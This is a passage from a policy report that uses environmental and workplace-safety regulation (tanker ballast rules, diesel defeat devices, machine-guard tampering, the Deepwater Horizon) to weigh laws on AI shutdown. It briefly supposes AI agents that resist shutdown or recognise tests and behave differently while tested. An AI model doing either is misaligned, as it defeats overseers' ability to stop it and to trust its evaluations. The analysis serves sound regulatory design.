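A rule that makes firms act on the risks they find therefore usually has to make them look for risks as well. How much the government has to require depends on how far a firm's interests overlap with the public's. If a firm would profit from carrying out its plan, requiring it to make one may be enough. Coglianese and Lazer think the government more often has to enforce both planning and action. Food processors, for instance, have some interest in keeping food safe, but people often can't trace contaminated food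 to a particular plant, so the plant may escape the consequences of its mistakes.

### The economists' case for outcome rules

Economists like outcome rules mainly because they should achieve the same result at a lower cost. Suppose two factories each have to halve their emissions. A filter would cost $1 million at the newer factory and $5 million at the older one, but the older factory could get the same result by switching fuel for $2 million. A rule requiring filters would cost $6 million in total, while an outcome rule would cost $3 million. Under the outcome rule, either factory could also adopt a better filter invented later without waiting for the regulator. Coglianese and Nash quote the economist Kip Viscusi, who called the chance to choose the cheapest method the "central advantage" of these rules.

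One reply is that a uniform outcome rule can waste money too, because it holds every firm to the same level even if some could go further at little cost and others could hardly reach it. Pollution regulators can deal with this by letting firms trade permits. Trading makes little sense for shutdown, because making one company's agent very easy to stop doesn't make another company's agent any easier to stop.

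An outcome rule that is cheap for firms may also be expensive for the government, which has to measure each firm's results. A participant in the 2002 workshop warned that an agency might get so involved in monitoring that it would be "essentially running everything again". Firms also have to pay to find a method, which small firms may find more expensive than following an instruction. Neither outcome rules nor means rules reward a firm for doing better than the limit.

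So the economists' argument is strongest when measurement is cheap and firms have several good methods to choose from. It doesn't show that an outcome rule will produce a safer result, since in the factory example the rule achieves the same result for less money.

### Coglianese's case against relying on them

Coglianese points to the lack of evidence for outcome rules, but he mainly argues that they can fail in ways their supporters tend to overlook. He describes four problems in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review.

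The flexibility of outcome rules doesn't end conflict. Businesses and environmental groups have both sued the US Environmental Protection Agency over its emissions limits, many of which are outcome rules.

Fraud is a more serious problem. A firm that is free to choose its own method may use that freedom to hide a breach, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars for seven years. A firm can also meet a test honestly while defeating its purpose, which Coglianese calls "teaching to the test". The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* uses school exams to compare the two problems. About a dozen educators in Atlanta faced prosecution for cheating, but critics also worry about schools that break no rules but teach pupils how to score well instead of the subject itself.

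The last problem is tunnel vision, in which a rule protects one goal at the expense of others. US regulators once required medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults also struggled to open the containers and then left them open. Similarly, the original air bag test used crash dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it created extra risks for children and smaller adults. A shutdown test that scored only obedience could have the same fault, because an agent that stopped for forged orders as well as real ones would score well.

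Regulators eventually corrected both tests by requiring that adults be able to open the containers and by adopting a more sophisticated test for air bags. This suggests that changing the test can often fix tunnel vision, although it can take years and people may be hurt in the meantime. Fraud is harder to fix this way if the firm knows the new test in advance.

The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that studies regulation, suggests that agencies consider large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely or would be costly. But if the regulator catches only one fraud in 1,000, deterring a $10,000 gain takes a fine of more than $10 million, so the regulator would usually have to improve detection first.

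Defenders of outcome rules can also answer that the alternatives have faults. Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can have these problems and that outcome rules may still be the best choice in some settings. Means rules can also hide uncertainty. A participant in the 2002 workshop called them a possible "fig leaf" because a regulator may require a device without knowing how much safety it provides. An outcome rule at least requires the regulator to state how much safety it wants.

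Workshop participants suggested preferring means-based rules when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. Neither condition is enough alone. If the risk is high but no technology reliably reduces it, the regulator has nothing useful to require.

### Five questions for a shutdown rule

A legislator can ask the same questions about a resistance ban and a stop-mechanism mandate:

1. Is the result measurable? If the regulator can only predict it, the law should say who has to prove that the prediction is sound.
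2. Is a working method known? If not, a means rule may require something useless, and an outcome rule may keep every system off the market.
3. Are the firms alike? They need to be similar in the respect that the rule covers, and to stay similar for as long as the rule is likely to last.
4. Do the firm and the regulator want the same thing? The further apart they are, the more the rule depends on detection and penalties.
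5. Can a firm game the test? It can if there is a way to pass, honestly or not, without producing the result that the law is meant to secure.

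## What does environmental regulation show?

Environmental regulators have sometimes applied an outcome-based rule and a means-based rule to the same polluters at the same time. These cases provide some of the evidence missing from the economists' argument for outcome-based rules. The case closest to a controlled comparison involves oil tankers.

### Oil tankers

An empty tanker takes on sea water, called ballast, to stay stable. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995) describes how, until the 1950s, crews filled some of the empty cargo tanks with ballast and washed out the others with sea water. The water mixed with the oil clinging to the tanks, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. Only about 0.4% of a cargo clings to the tanks, but on an average tanker that came to 400 tons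 a voyage. The world's tankers discharged a million tonnes or more each year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, regulates oil discharges in two ways. Its outcome rules set three limits. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, captains may discharge only ballast that leaves no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere they may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. The total for any one ballast voyage may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity.

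The last limit is by far the strictest. Mitchell's figures imply that the average tanker carried about 100,000 tons, so under this limit it could discharge roughly 7 tons instead of 400. Under the per-mile limit alone, the same ship could have legally discharged all 400 tons over about 7,400 miles.

MARPOL's means-based rules cover two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so it doesn't touch the cargo oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water, which leaves less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other. Those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

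The equipment rules looked clearly worse on cost than the discharge limits. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful operating procedures could meet the discharge limits and save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid a more expensive American proposal for double hulls.

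In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) nevertheless found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. The two sets of rules covered the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong economic reasons to break both. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules, particularly how easily governments could detect and punish a breach.

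| Rule | What could reveal a breach | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil near coasts | Patrol aircraft and ships | Courts of the country that detected it |
| At most 60 litres per mile | Patrol aircraft and ships | Courts of the country where the tanker was registered |
| At most 1/15,000 of capacity | Inspectors at the port where the tanker next loaded oil | Courts of that country or of the country of registration |
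| Required equipment | Inspectors during construction or in any port | Courts of the detecting country, which could also detain the ship |

Inspectors enforcing the 1/15,000 limit had to look for tanks that were too clean, because a crew that had kept its oily waste on board would still have some when the ship returned to load. Spotless tanks meant that the crew had dumped the waste at sea. Inspectors could make this check only in countries that exported oil, which probably had little to gain from prosecuting the ships that collected it. The country where a tanker was registered might be no more willing to prosecute. Mitchell observes that countries with strong shipping interests had little interest in regulating the industry.

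By contrast, inspectors at any port could find a missing ballast tank on any visit, and a detained ship earns nothing. To evade the rule, an owner also had to get a non-compliant ship through construction, whereas a captain could break the discharge limits on any voyage, far from land.

Captains broke a rule that could save $17,000 worth of oil, apparently because the crew did the extra work while much of the benefit went to the oil's owners. Oil companies, which owned the cargo, were especially keen on the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent tanker owners to conserve oil that they would otherwise have dumped.

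One limit of Mitchell's comparison is that it measures how many owners obeyed the rules, not how much oil stayed out of the sea. The two sets of rules also differed in enforcement, because governments could detain a ship over its equipment. That power may explain some of the equipment rules' success, and a treaty could in principle attach it to a discharge limit. Some owners also had their own reasons to install part of the equipment. Barker and Allsop (1981), in *Crude Oil Washing*, explain that the technique became standard on very large tankers because it saved time spent washing tanks with water, and that it also prevented sludge from building up.

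The National Academies' appendix *Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities* estimates that tankers discharged about 36,000 tonnes of cargo oil in 1999, a small fraction of the earlier million tonnes. By then, more than two-thirds of the tanker fleet had segregated tanks or double hulls. The estimate uses compliance rates of 90% to 99%, depending on ship size, that were assumed rather than measured. On those assumptions, about 8% of tankers broke the rules and accounted for about 80% of the oil.

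The same estimates suggest that the required tanks limit discharges even when a tanker's oil monitor fails or the crew bypasses it. The monitor should sound an alarm and stop a discharge that contains too much oil. Without a working monitor, a crude oil tanker with segregated tanks or a double hull discharges an estimated 38 tonnes a year, compared with about 500 for one without them.

### Ships' ballast water

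Ballast water can also carry species from one port to another, where they may damage the ecosystem. An international convention and US rules therefore set standards for the organisms in discharged ballast water. These are outcome rules, but ships generally meet them by installing a treatment system of a type regulators have approved.

Wei Chen, a consultant, and nine co-authors argue in an article for the shipping publisher Riviera that authorities enforce the approval of equipment rather than the quality of the water ships discharge. During a voluntary trial period without penalties, 50% of sampling events found water that exceeded the limits. Yet only 1% of 170,000 inspections found deficiencies. Inspectors could evidently find a ship's equipment and certificates in order even when its discharged water broke the standard.

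Poor maintenance does not explain all the failures. Chen and colleagues cite a document submitted to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, that reported poor discharges even where crews had installed, maintained and operated approved equipment correctly. Most of the excess consisted of organisms at least 50 micrometres across, which are harder to kill. Some suppliers have also recently removed the filters from their systems, which exposes the rest of the equipment to organisms too large for it to handle.

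New systems also have to pass a commissioning test on board. Ships passed these tests although the equipment removed only about 15 of every 16 organisms, a much smaller share than the original approval tests required. Presumably the water going in had few enough organisms for the water coming out to meet the limit. Chen and colleagues suggest unannounced tests instead, noting that crews receive advice on preparing for the test, including work that they don't repeat in normal operation.

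The United States tried having shipowners sample their own discharges and submit the results. The reports contained so many inconsistencies that regulators could not use them for enforcement. The article recommends independent sampling at least once a year.

The 50% figure has limitations. Ships that volunteer for sampling may differ from the rest. A sample slightly over the limit also counts as a failure, just like one far above it, and a failing system may still kill most of the organisms that an untreated ship would release. Several of the article's authors work for companies that serve the shipping industry, and some of those companies might gain from compulsory sampling. But the samples would have to be very unrepresentative for the true failure rate to be near 1%.

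Equipment rules worked for tankers because segregated tanks keep oil and ballast apart by their layout, so installing them achieves most of the result. A ballast water treatment system has to kill organisms each time it is used, in water that varies from port to port, and its certificate shows only that the design once passed a test. A mechanism for stopping an AI agent would be more like the treatment system, because changes to the software around it could stop it working.

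Regulators used to license wastewater plants after construction without monitoring their discharge, and the pollution continued. From the 1970s, the US permit system required plants to keep measuring their discharge as a condition of the licence. Plants still used treatment equipment, but their licences now depended on what it achieved.

### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

The first two cases are mostly about whether firms complied, while the regulation of sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal, shows how different rules affect technology over time. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) compares how three periods of American regulation affected scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust.

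The first rule, which covered boilers whose construction began after August 17, 1971, required plants to keep their emissions below a set rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based the rate on the best proven technology, but plants could meet it by burning low-sulphur coal.

Congress made that harder in 1977. Most new coal plants now had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, whatever coal they burned. Popp reports that the aim was to protect mining jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. The requirement covered boilers whose construction began after September 18, 1978. It was still an outcome rule in form, but in effect it required plants to install scrubbers.

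The details show how a badly chosen result can distort a rule. A plant had to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide and emit less than 1.2 pounds per million BTU of heat, or remove 70% and emit less than 0.6 pounds. Suppose one plant's coal would emit only 0.8 pounds without treatment. The plant is already below 1.2, but it still has to build a scrubber and remove 70%, which cuts its emissions to 0.24 pounds. Another plant's coal would emit 5 pounds without treatment. That plant complies by removing 90%, although it still emits 0.5 pounds, about twice as much as the first plant. The percentage requirement measured how well the scrubber worked, which is different from how much pollution people breathe.

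The third approach, from 1990, repealed the 90% requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, and a plant that cut more than required could sell its leftover allowances. From 2000 the programme covered more than 2,000 plants and capped their total emissions at about half the 1980 level. Plants could choose how to cut emissions. Popp cites an estimate that 45% of the 1995 reductions came from scrubbers and 55% from switching fuels.

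Patents for controlling sulphur dioxide peaked before trading began and fell after 1990, although economists had predicted that trading would encourage more invention. Popp argues that the purpose of the inventions mattered more than their number. Under the 90% rule, a company gained from a scrubber that was cheaper to run, but not from removing 95%. Under trading, every extra ton it removed was worth money.

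To test this, he studied 180 scrubbers at coal plants and built a measure of the knowledge available when each one started up:

*K(t) = sum over s of e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) × PAT(t − s)*

*PAT(t − s)* is the number of relevant patents granted *s* years before year *t*. The first term reduces the weight of old patents as they become obsolete, at a rate β₁ of 0.1. The second increases the weight of new ones as they spread through the industry, at a rate β₂ of 0.25. At these rates, a patent has its largest effect after four years, when it counts for about 0.48 of its full weight.

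Popp then estimated how this stock of knowledge affected the share of sulphur dioxide that new scrubbers removed, controlling for coal prices and the rules each plant faced. A patent from the 1990s raised the share by about 0.024 percentage points after four years. Inventors obtained about 66 patents a year, so each year's patents together added roughly 1.6 points. The patents from each year before 1990 added only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

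The scrubbers show the same pattern. Of 41 installed under the 1977 requirement, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulfur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Of 26 plants that started up their scrubbers in the 1990s and were not covered by either of the two earlier rules, 73% removed at least 95%.

Companies innovated under the 90% rule, but they did it to save money. The average patent from before 1990 cut a scrubber's annual running cost, which averaged $3.05 million, by about $4,100 after four years. If the savings from separate patents add up, each year's roughly 70 patents cut that cost by nearly a tenth. Newer patents saved about $6,400 each.

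Popp considered whether inventions from the 1970s could have been good at removing sulphur but gone unused until the 1990s, when they became worth installing. He repeated the analysis assuming that a patent took 17 years to have its full effect, and the older patents still made almost no difference.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport over the same period, so the plants that still chose scrubbers in the 1990s may have been those that could use them best. The 1990 law also gave extra allowances to plants that installed technology removing at least 90%, so part of the improvement may be due to a bonus for a particular kind of equipment. The sample is also small, at 26 scrubbers.

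Popp's results are also unfavorable to a simple emission limit. After he allowed for other factors, scrubbers from the period of the 1971 limit were about 6.4 percentage points less efficient than those of the 1990s, while scrubbers under the 90% rule were only 2.8 points less efficient. Companies did not build better scrubbers just because they were free to choose a method. They did so once they could sell the extra reductions, which a fixed limit doesn't reward.

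A ban on shutdown resistance would probably have a fixed pass mark too. A regulator could raise the mark as technology improved, but Popp notes that this can discourage invention, because a company that develops something better may only face a stricter rule as a result. He does not test whether this happened with scrubbers.

### Diesel engines that passed only when tested

Diesel emission limits are outcome rules. Manufacturers certify their engines in a laboratory test that the regulator has published, so they know the test conditions in advance.

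In the 1990s, the American test for heavy truck engines simulated only city driving. Manufacturers had begun to fit electronic controllers that could adjust an engine to its conditions. On long stretches of highway, the controllers switched the engine to a mode that burned less fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The EPA put the resulting emissions at up to three times the permitted level and counted 1.3 million engines with such software, which it called illegal "defeat devices". *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash's summary of their article *The Law of the Test*, reports more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

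In October 1998 seven manufacturers settled. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) put their total cost at more than $1 billion, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in any environmental case. Spread over 1.3 million engines, the penalty comes to about $64 per engine, and $1 billion comes to about $770.

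The EPA estimated that the software improved fuel economy by 4% to 8%. An owner who spent $20,000 a year on fuel for a truck would save $800 to $1,600 a year, so a manufacturer could expect the software to help it sell more engines. A manufacturer that weighed the expected penalty against the gain might have found the software worthwhile even if it was certain of being caught.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law. They argued that the numerical limits applied only to test conditions and that their software did not count as a defeat device. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, think the case against the companies was less clear than the EPA suggested. They quote a California official who said in 1997 that the rules had not required manufacturers to minimise emissions in all conditions. Caterpillar, one of the seven manufacturers, helped fund their research,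 but much of their evidence about what the EPA knew comes from a report by US House of Representatives committee staff.

According to that report, the EPA had several early warnings. In June 1991 Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials data on a competitor's engine whose timing changed after it had run longer than the test. An EPA employee who reviewed the data concluded that manufacturers were using electronic controls to tune engines to the test. The next month a programmer told the agency that the manufacturer Detroit Diesel had hired him to write defeat-device code. Environmental groups raised the problem in 1995 and north-eastern states did so in 1996, but the EPA did not sue until 1998.

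The regulator therefore had enough information, but its test covered too few conditions, and manufacturers could point out that they had passed it. Regulators can find that a firm is gaming a rule and still be slow to act if the firm has arguably kept to the letter of it.

On September 18, 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only while a test was running. According to an article by the law firm CLM, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit on the road. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold 11 million cars with the software, nearly half a million of them in the United States. Coglianese and Nash report a $14.7 billion judgment, or roughly $30,000 for each car sold there. The prospect of such a penalty evidently hadn't deterred Volkswagen, which may well have expected never to be caught.

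Both scandals involved outcome rules, but a rule requiring particular equipment would not necessarily have prevented them. Volkswagen's cars had working emission controls, which the software turned down on the road. An inspector who checked only that the parts were present would have passed them. Ships with approved ballast equipment can similarly have bad discharges, though Volkswagen's failure was deliberate.

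It is also hard to tell from these cases how often firms game outcome rules, because they include only the firms that regulators caught. An engine that exceeds its emissions limit on the road may still be cleaner than it would have been without the limit.

### How regulators changed the diesel test

The settlements required the truck-engine makers to fix older engines when owners had them rebuilt and to meet tighter limits early. In 2002, a court refused a request from Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel to delay the October deadline. The EPA expected the settlement to prevent 75 million tons of nitrogen oxides (*Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*).

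Regulators also moved much of the emissions testing onto the road. A federal test procedure (reproduced by FindLaw) measures emissions from trucks in use across a broad range of engine speeds and loads, under conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet. Manufacturers have to run such tests on engines in service, and the EPA publishes the data. An engine that performs well only on the laboratory cycle is now much more likely to be detected.

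The new tests had gaps too. Before the EPA revised its rules again, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* pointed out that engines on the road could exceed their certified emissions levels by half. The laboratory test left out idling and slow driving, when a truck's catalyst can cool below about 200°C and stop working properly. The advocacy group expected the EPA to add a separate test for these conditions. Each new test left less room for gaming, but the regulator still had to work out which conditions it had missed.

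Another approach builds enforcement into the truck. Engines with the newer catalysts need a supply of fluid to neutralise nitrogen oxides. If the system fails or the fluid runs out, the truck's software eventually limits its speed, whether or not an inspector ever sees the fault. Regulators call this an inducement. Like a segregated ballast tank, it makes a breach harder to continue, instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

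Truck operators dislike the inducement rules, and the EPA has been weakening them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* describes a change that lets trucks travel thousands of miles after a failure before the final limit applies, up from a couple of hundred. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to amend the rules again, along with its emission standards for new truck engines from 2027. The advocacy group fears that the proposal would end the inducements altogether. A group of states opposed the proposal in August, in comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), arguing that the EPA relied on manufacturers' costs and users' complaints without properly considering the extra pollution. A device that stops people from breaking a rule can thus last only as long as regulators tolerate the complaints it causes.

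### What carries over to shutdown

In these four cases, the type of rule matters less than whether one inspection shows what conditions will be like afterwards. A segregated tank found in port in March will still be there in June, but a clean ballast sample or a good laboratory result is much weaker evidence about the following months because it depends on how the equipment runs. This explains why requiring a device succeeded on tankers and disappointed in ballast treatment, although inspectors could easily see the device in both cases.

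If a law required a stop mechanism, the mechanism would probably stay installed, but only a fresh test would show whether it still halted the system after a software update. A ban on resisting shutdown would be more like the truck-engine limits, because a test can include only some of the conditions a product meets in use.

Firms in the four cases also improved whatever the rules rewarded. Utilities made scrubbers cheaper under the 90% rule and more effective under trading. Truck-engine makers used a real advance, electronic control, to save fuel in conditions that the test omitted. Flexibility encourages invention but doesn't determine what firms invent. A legislator who chooses a resistance ban to encourage better techniques would therefore need a test that only a better technique can pass.

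Firms had reason to game a test when they knew it in advance, could tell when it was under way and gained from behaving differently the rest of the time. Shipowners had little reason to game the ballast-tank rule, because once an owner had paid $5 million for separate tanks, leaving them unused would have saved very little. Unannounced tests and road tests remove some of a firm's advance knowledge, but they don't reduce the gain from cheating.

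Defeat devices also needed programmers to write them, which is how the EPA came to hear from one in 1991. An AI system might recognise a test without anyone programming it to. The developer could then believe its own results, and no employee would have anything to report.

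## What does workplace and industrial safety regulation show about required stop devices?

Workplace and industrial safety rules often deal with how to stop a dangerous machine and keep it stopped, a problem much like AI shutdown. Many require a particular device, and companies have often installed it without getting the protection regulators expected. Workers have disabled stop devices that slowed them down. Equipment that worked in a workshop has failed in a real emergency, and a fault in one device has sometimes affected its duplicate.

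### Locks that keep a machine off

A stopped machine can still maim a repair worker if a colleague turns it back on. In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued a standard to prevent this, 29 CFR 1910.147, usually called the lockout/tagout standard.

In lockout, before reaching into a machine, the worker cuts off its energy at a device such as a circuit breaker or shut-off valve, locks that device and keeps the key until the repair is done. This gives control over restarting to the person whom a restart would hurt. In tagout, the worker hangs a warning tag on the device instead, which works only if colleagues read the tag and obey it. The standard combines a means rule with a management rule that requires each employer to develop its own lockout programme and train workers to follow it.

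OSHA reviewed the first decade of its lockout/tagout standard in *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000). The agency estimated that the standard protected 3.3 million workers at a million workplaces, and credited it with cutting deaths from machines that started unexpectedly by 20% to 55% in the car and steel industries.

Those figures come from two unions' records of members' deaths. The steelworkers' records showed a 55% fall over seven years at ten companies. The car workers' records, according to the review, showed a fall of 20% a year from 1989 to 1997. That annual figure and the summary can't both be right, because a 20% fall every year for eight years would have cut deaths by more than 80%.

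OSHA also cited a study that compared 157 injured wood-product workers in Maine with 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were three times less likely to work somewhere with a lockout programme. OSHA claimed only an association, and employers that run such programmes may be more careful in other ways.

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the standard. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007, *Injury Prevention*) tried to find out by studying machinery deaths in American manufacturing from 1980 to 2001. The death rate hardly changed in the 1980s, then fell by about 4.6% a year from 1990, when the standard took effect. That adds up to a fall of about 40% over eleven years, which looks like a success for the rule.

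But the effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for economic and demographic changes. They then estimated a rise of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time production workers, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.25. They also found no benefit when they compared manufacturing with groups that the standard should not have affected.

The researchers could have missed a modest benefit from locks because they counted all machinery deaths, including many that a lock could not have prevented. They suggested that some employers had used lockout before the law required it, while others ignored the law afterwards. OSHA's review supports the second explanation, since it found substantial noncompliance and listed the standard among the five that its inspectors cited most often. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) still ranked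 it among the most frequently cited in manufacturing.

Lockout is hard to enforce because workers must repeat it for every repair. An inspector can ask to see a factory's lockout programme on any visit, but a mechanic who skips the lock during a ten-minute repair leaves no trace. The ballast tanks on oil tankers were easier to regulate because they stayed in place between inspections.

### Guards that workers disable

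Many machines have a movable cover with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the cover. Workers can defeat the interlock by removing the switch or by fitting a dummy part that makes the switch behave as though the cover were shut.

German accident insurers have tried twice to find out how often people tamper with machines' protective devices. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, estimates from the experts' answers that people had tampered with the devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or for particular tasks. Most of the machines were fairly new and carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements, so old technology was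 not the main problem. A check at the time of sale would have missed the tampering.

The insurers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated on average that people defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Permanent tampering is especially dangerous because it also exposes people who don't know about it.

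The two surveys show no clear sign of improvement in the most comparable sector. The earlier study, which estimated 37%, concentrated on metalworking, and the later survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The later survey's overall estimate was lower, at 27%, and 57% of its respondents thought tampering had become less common over ten years. Both surveys rely on estimates, though, and the insurers recruited the later respondents partly through trade fairs and social media, so people who already cared about tampering may have been more likely to answer.

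The later survey is more useful for its comparison of safeguards:

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who thought people defeated it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked covers | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats | 14.9% |

DGUV attributes this to workers finding the protective devices less of a hindrance. Respondents most often linked tampering to finding and clearing faults (63%), setting up the machine (52%) and repairing it (51%), which is consistent with that explanation because all three tasks may require a worker to watch moving parts closely. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German commission on safety standards, attributes much of the problem to machines that provide no safe way to do these jobs.

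*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, commissioned by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, found similar reasons for defeating interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools. Managers, supervisors and operators all described this as the norm, although the sample was small and the researchers warned that it might not represent the whole industry.

According to Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, the British operators complained that they couldn't see the work properly through the guard, especially once flying metal had scratched the window. Some workpieces were too large to fit behind it. Clearing waste without stopping the machine also saved time, and experienced operators believed they knew how to do it safely. A few people thought manufacturers fitted guards mainly to show compliance with the regulations.

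Procter runs a company that makes guards, so he has a commercial interest in better ones, but his suggestions follow from the complaints. Designers can provide clearer windows, cameras and a restricted mode that lets a machine run while its guard is open. They can also use coded switches, which can't be defeated with a dummy part, though a coded switch alone would leave the operator with the same reason to look for a way around it.

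Managers also affect how often safeguards are defeated. Half of the German respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About 37% of respondents in those companies reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 18% in the others. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between companies, since small firms tolerated tampering more often. More than a fifth of respondents had also seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards on site, and several described machines that arrived with substitute parts for doing so.

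A stop device that works perfectly can still give little protection if it interferes with the job and supervisors let workers bypass it. Engineers might likewise bypass a stop mechanism for an AI agent if they lose the agent's unfinished work each time they halt it.

### A press control that nobody would certify

Mechanical power presses shape metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a fixed bed. On a full-revolution press, the ram cannot stop partway through a cycle. A part-revolution press has a brake that can stop the ram partway, so a sensor called a light curtain can trigger the brake when it detects a hand between the ram and the bed.

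OSHA's 1971 standard let employers use light curtains to stop a press but not to start one. Operators had to start each cycle by pressing two buttons at once, which kept both hands out of danger, or by using a pedal, often with a harness that pulled their hands back. These arrangements were tiring and slow, and they did not protect anyone else near the press.

In 1988 OSHA changed the rule so that a light curtain could also start a part-revolution press when the danger zone was empty. The agency expected output per press to rise by about 24% and the net savings to industry to reach $100 million to $129 million a year. The rule required independent organisations approved by OSHA to validate each system when the employer installed it and to check it every year.

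Fifteen years later, nobody had become a validator. Two organisations had briefly shown interest, according to OSHA's (2004) review of the failure. Without a validator, no employer could legally use the new control except Interlake Stamping, an Ohio company that had had special permission since 1976.

The people OSHA interviewed agreed on the main reason, which was that a validator had to confirm that no single failure could cause an injury. Nobody could honestly confirm this, because a mechanical press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission. If one of them breaks at the wrong moment, the ram may keep falling even if the light curtain detects someone.

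Testing organisations also feared lawsuits if a worker lost a hand on a press they had approved. They usually tested one kind of product, such as a hard hat, against a specific standard, whereas this rule covered the press, sensor, controls and installation together.

OSHA was strict partly because Germany and Sweden had government certification of similar equipment, and both industry and unions had recommended independent validation. The agency also believed that other machines using the same kind of control stopped when they failed, while mechanical presses kept going. Industry experts later disputed this, pointing out that hydraulic presses can also fail with the ram still moving.

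The harm from the rule going unused is hard to measure. Interlake's president reported that no worker had been injured while using the system in 26 years, which is encouraging but is one company's account of its own record. Employers reported between 54 and 68 amputations a year on mechanical presses from 1995 to 2000, and OSHA thought these reports were incomplete. Bypassed safety systems were the most common cause in the accident reports, at 193 of 931 entries, followed by accidental starts at 138.

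A light curtain that starts the press might have reduced both tampering and accidental starts. The press would not run if an operator disabled the curtain, and there would be no pedal to step on by mistake. The US research institute for occupational safety told OSHA that the new control was a better way to limit tampering, although another commenter noted that people can bypass light curtains too.

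In 2004 OSHA decided to adopt an industry standard that did not require validation. OSHA's list of notices shows that it renewed the paperwork approval for the 1988 rule in September 2025, so the change was still incomplete two decades later.

The 1988 rule allowed the new control but did not require it, according to Oregon OSHA's *Power Presses* (1989), so employers could keep using the old methods. If the rule had required the control, employers would have had to break the law or shut down their presses. California's idea of having independent organisations verify AI shutdowns raises the same question of what a verifier would have to vouch for.

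### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves, sat on top of the well nearly a mile below the rig. Its last-resort device was the blind shear ram, which the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to a massive pair of metal scissors. Its two blades are meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

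By 2010, US rules required a company applying to drill to show that its blind shear rams could cut the drill pipe in the hole at the highest surface pressure it expected. The rules therefore required both a device and a capability, but the company did not have to demonstrate a cut in blowout-like conditions.

The regulator had reason to doubt the equipment years earlier. *Review of Shear Ram Capabilities*, published by BSEE, the agency that now regulates American offshore drilling, summarises tests from 2002. In workshop tests, the rams of five out of seven rigs cut the pipe and sealed. When the testers accounted for conditions during actual drilling, three out of six did. Seven rigs are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole fleet, but two failures in seven is worrying for a last-resort device.

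WEST Engineering Services, the firm that did the work, found that many operators and drilling contractors had chosen not to run such tests when they accepted a new or rebuilt rig. Some that did test discovered that their normal control pressure couldn't cut the pipe. The regulator commissioned another study in 2004. Its main question, according to BSEE's *Evaluation of Sheer Ram Capabilities*, was whether a rig could cut its pipe in the most demanding conditions it should expect. Drillers also knew that shear rams couldn't cut the thick joints between sections of pipe, or pipe with tools inside it, as the Anchorage Daily News (2010) reported a month after the accident.

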